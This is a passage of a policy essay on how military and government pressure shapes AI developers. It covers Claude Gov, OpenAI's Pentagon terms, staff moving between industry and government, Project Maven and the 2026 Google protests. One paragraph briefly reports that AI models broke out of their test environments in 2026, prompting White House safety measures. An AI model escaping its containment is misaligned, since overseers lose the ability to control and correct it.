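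The principles probably reflect several pressures. The document exists because of military demand, since OpenAI would not have needed five pages on targeting and surveillance without military customers. Its limits look more like a response to the public criticism and staff unease that followed the February deal. OpenAI's leaders may also believe that democracies need these tools, but no outside evidence can separate that belief from the company's interest in selling them.

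### Has military work changed the models?

Anthropic's Claude Gov models exist because of national security customers. The company built them from those customers' feedback, according to *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). They refuse less often when working with classified material, understand intelligence and defence documents better, and are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security. Ordinary businesses have no use for a model that handles classified documents, so civilian demand cannot explain the product. The Pentagon also wanted OpenAI to supply "mission models" that rarely refuse, although OpenAI denies agreeing to that wording.

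Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety tests as its other models. That offers some reassurance, but tests designed for public use may not cover how a model behaves when an analyst asks it to assess an intercepted message. The company has published few details about how it adapted the models or how often they refuse requests.

There is no public evidence that military work has changed how any developer trains its main commercial models. Such evidence might be a published test in which a new version of ChatGPT answered far more questions about weapons after a Pentagon contract, or a developer's statement that it had trained a public model on military data. Albergotti reports that OpenAI planned to give the Pentagon the same ChatGPT that everyone else uses, with the standard safeguards. If the military uses the civilian product, the developer has little reason to redesign it.

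Military demand also gives developers little financial reason to change what they build, because the Pentagon is such a small customer. Better programming skills, for example, are worth billions of dollars a year in civilian sales, so developers work on them anyway and the Pentagon benefits without requesting them.

Government has had more visible effects on safety testing, though not mainly through the Pentagon. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains America's nuclear weapons, built a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic then applied it to ordinary users' conversations with Claude. This changed a commercial product at a security agency's prompting, but made it more restrictive. Anthropic had been worried about nuclear misuse for years, so the agency's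 contribution was probably its secret knowledge of which questions are dangerous.

In summer 2026, after AI models had broken out of their test environments, the White House worked with AI companies on secret safety measures. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, describes the companies as pitching ideas so that they would keep getting federal contracts. A developer might accept a safety measure to protect its government business, but it would also want to prevent another breakout for the sake of its other customers.

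### People who move between the two

Developers have hired many former defence and intelligence officials. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives on national security, was previously deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary and spent more than 15 years in defence policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council that included Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary.

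Some executives have gone the other way without leaving their jobs. In June 2025 the Army Reserve created Detachment 201 and commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels:

- Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer
- Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief
- Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer
- Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer

They were to advise the Army for about 120 hours a year on matters such as recruiting technical specialists and using commercial technology. The Army said they would not work on projects that could benefit their companies.

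That rule guards against the most obvious abuse, in which an executive helps write the requirements for a contract that his company then wins. It does less to prevent subtler effects. An officer who spends weeks hearing about the Army's problems will know what it might buy next, even if he never sees a contract. He may also come to identify with the Army and argue its case inside his company.

The hiring and the commissions are weak evidence of who influenced whom. OpenAI dropped its military ban five months before Nakasone joined and 17 months before Weil became an officer, so its interest in defence work came first. Its $200 million Pentagon award came three days after the commissioning ceremony, but negotiations must have begun earlier. Companies that have decided to sell to the military hire people who understand it.

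Not all former officials take the Pentagon's side. Leon Panetta supported Anthropic in court. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept in March 2026 that he had no confidence in the wording of OpenAI's contract limits and did not believe the contract really contained the exclusion of agencies such as the NSA. Carson has a conflict of interest because he co-founded a political group that campaigns for AI safety regulation and is partly funded by Anthropic.

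There is no public record of such people changing a particular decision, such as a former official persuading colleagues at a board meeting to drop a restriction. Without a record of that kind, nobody can show that they changed a developer's conduct.

### Arguments about China

Developers often use national security to argue for policies that have little to do with the armed forces. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that American companies could lose the AI race to China if copyright law stopped them from training on published works. Google argued around the same time that breaking it up would harm national security. In its programme for selling to foreign governments, OpenAI offers to build an international coalition around "U.S.-built democratic AI".

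Companies have cited competition with China to argue for opposite policies, each of which suited the business of the companies that supported it. Anthropic cited it in calling for tighter limits on chip exports, and Nvidia in calling for looser ones. Clegg used it to promote open models. In August 2026 dozens of companies and investors signed a letter, published by Microsoft (2026), in which they argued that open-weight AI would extend American technological leadership. They also asked the government not to impose sweeping restrictions on the techniques companies use to build on and improve existing models.

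The arguments may still be right, since Chinese competition is real and at least some of these policies would affect it. But when companies on both sides of a dispute appeal to national security, their appeals are weak evidence of what the military wants. They are attempts by developers to influence the government, rather than examples of military demand shaping what developers do.

### What the government can give and take away

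Many government decisions matter more to a developer than a $200 million contract. In August 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally monopolised internet search. The Justice Department wanted the company to sell its Chrome browser, but the judge refused to order the sale in September 2025. Google's search business brings in roughly $200 billion a year, about a thousand times the ceiling of its frontier AI agreement. No evidence links the antitrust cases to Google's decisions about the Pentagon, but they show why its small military revenue is not a reliable measure of how much it cares about the administration's goodwill.

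Other favours include permits and power connections for data centres, export licences, and federal help against state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, as several developers had wanted. Industry-wide benefits like this give companies a shared reason to stay friendly with Washington, but no particular reason for any one of them to accept the Pentagon's terms.

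The June 2026 export order applied more direct pressure. Anthropic made several concessions within weeks to get its models back online, which makes this one of the clearest cases of government influence on a frontier developer. But the Commerce Department's stated aim was to keep the models from foreign intelligence services, not to supply American forces.

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act had no such effect, because Anthropic still refused his terms and he never acted on the threat. The act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. It is simplest to apply to something a company already sells, such as steel plate. The Pentagon would have been ordering Claude without its limits, and lawyers disagree about whether that is the same product on different terms or a new product that Anthropic would have to create. No court has ruled on the question.

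In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the act more mildly, to make AI developers report when they trained very powerful models and share their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Nationalisation is a more distant threat. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to develop AI as capable as humans. The government showed it was willing to own part of a technology company when it took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's share prospectus. But the government has not taken over any frontier developer, and no developer is known to have changed a product or policy to avoid nationalisation.

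### Project Maven

Employees have resisted military demand, and in 2018 those at Google succeeded. The company had been developing AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon project that later led to Palantir's Maven Smart System. In April, thousands of employees signed a petition calling on Pichai to cancel the work. Accounts of how many resigned range from several to the "dozens" reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018).

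Google decided that June not to renew the contract and published the principles that ruled out weapons work. In a separate post for its cloud customers, it acknowledged that it would have to pass up some government contracts. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary security approvals.

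The protest changed what Google did but did not stop the Pentagon, because Palantir and other companies took over the work. By December 2022 Google was doing military work again, under a large cloud contract it shared with other companies. Its ban on weapons lasted less than seven years. EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the reversal, complains in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that vague language replaced the ban.

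### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, many of them from its AI laboratory DeepMind, asked Pichai to reject all classified work. They argued that nobody at Google could see how the military used the company's models on a secret network, or stop a harmful use. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* carries the Washington Post's account of the letter. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the letter openly, but Google signed its classified agreement within hours of it.

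The 2018 petition had about 4,000 signatures, equal to nearly 5% of the some 85,000 employees at Google's parent company at the time. The 2026 letter had the support of about 0.3% of a workforce of around 190,000. That percentage understates the letter's weight, because senior AI researchers are hard to replace and DeepMind is a small part of the company. Still, the lower share suggests that Google's managers had less to fear from a general revolt in 2026 than in 2018.

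DeepMind staff in London also tried to form a union. They wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the 2018 promise on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let employees refuse projects on moral grounds. Google replied that staff had not yet voted to unionise and that it valued constructive dialogue, according to Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google’s Pentagon Partnership* (2026).

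Other employees left. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, wrote a contract framework with red lines and oversight rules and tried to persuade senior colleagues to support it. In his July account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he says that management had insisted Google would not give in and that his framework was not evaluated. He also says that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, maintained that Google's principles had not changed. Collins (2026) reports in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a Google director had left in June over the same contracts.

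Sofia Liguori, who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the classified deal. She took sick leave and holiday until she resigned in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she also objected to Google's cloud contract with Israel. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to. These resignations and objections are not known to have changed the agreement.

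Employees elsewhere have had a little more success. OpenAI spent months considering whether its staff would accept a military version of ChatGPT, and Albergotti reports that it settled on the standard version. Some employees favoured the deal because they did not want to give Grok an advantage. In September 2025 Microsoft cut an Israeli military intelligence unit off from some of its services, after months of staff protests and an investigation by *The Guardian* into the unit's surveillance of Palestinians. The investigation may have mattered more than the protests, since Microsoft had fired several of the protesters.

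Several differences likely explain why Google's staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026. Project Maven needed engineers to build something specifically for the Pentagon, and they could refuse. Gemini already existed, so far fewer people had to cooperate to adapt it for a secret network. By 2026 Google was also more committed to selling cloud services to governments. In 2018 the Pentagon did not try to punish the company for leaving, but by April 2026 Google's managers had seen what happened to Anthropic.

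Most AI specialists may never have agreed with the protesters. In a 2020 CSET survey, most of the American AI professionals who responded were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and they were more willing when the project had a humanitarian purpose. The survey predates both ChatGPT and the Iran war, so opinion may have shifted since.

### Is this a new military-industrial complex?

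In 1961 President Eisenhower warned about the influence of the "military-industrial complex", the combination of large armed forces and a permanent arms industry with a shared interest in military spending. Several scholars now see technology companies joining or replacing the old arms makers. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, made this case in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (2024), a paper for Brown University's Costs of War project.

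González points to money and personal connections. He calculated that the five largest military and intelligence contracts with major technology companies between 2018 and 2022 had ceilings totalling at least $53 billion. Venture capital firms had also invested heavily in defence start-ups, and former officials were moving into both kinds of company. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, begins in 1993, when William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, invited about two dozen defence executives to dinner and told them that falling budgets could not support them all. The companies merged, and according to the essay, Silicon Valley firms later remade the contracting system that remained.

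The $53 billion figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes the Army's goggles contract with Microsoft. That contract had a ceiling of about $22 billion, or 40% of the total, and actual spending never came close to that. Firms in the old military-industrial complex also depended on the Pentagon in a way that frontier developers do not. Lockheed Martin got 73% of its 2024 sales from the US government, compared with under 1% at Anthropic. Palantir and Anduril fit Eisenhower's description far better than frontier developers do.

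The AI Now Institute studies the social effects of AI and often criticises the industry. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), its researchers Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that debate about military AI had focused on whether models could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. They thought this distracted from uses that were already spreading, such as surveillance and choosing targets. They also warned that commercial models contain personal data and security weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

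Khlaaf sees danger in company power as well as military power. When she discussed the disputed OpenAI clause with Biddle, she objected to private companies deciding how a model should limit targeting, which she considers the state's responsibility. The Pentagon agrees that companies should not make these decisions, but it wants fewer limits, whereas Khlaaf wants tighter ones.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, questions companies' distinction between weapons and other military work. She told The Intercept in 2024 that a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control, so a company that supports that system cannot honestly claim to have nothing to do with weapons. Her argument applies well to software that ranks targets but is less persuasive for help with travel forms, unless any help to an army counts as taking part in its wars.

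Alex Karp thinks technology companies have been too distant from the military, and Palantir, the company he runs, would gain directly from the closer ties he recommends. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley began with government money and a national purpose, then spent its talent on advertising and photo-sharing apps. Their evidence is mostly historical, and the early markets for computers and chips support their account of Silicon Valley's origins. But those markets grew far beyond the Pentagon because civilians bought the products, including some that Karp considers trivial.

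Goodman's account of the 1990s and Ding and Dafoe's work on electricity suggest instead that civilian markets drive the technology and armed forces adapt to what those markets produce. Developers' funding supports this view for the models themselves, since almost all the money for training comes from investors and civilian customers. Funding is a weaker guide to contract terms, because a small customer backed by state power can get far better terms than its spending would justify.
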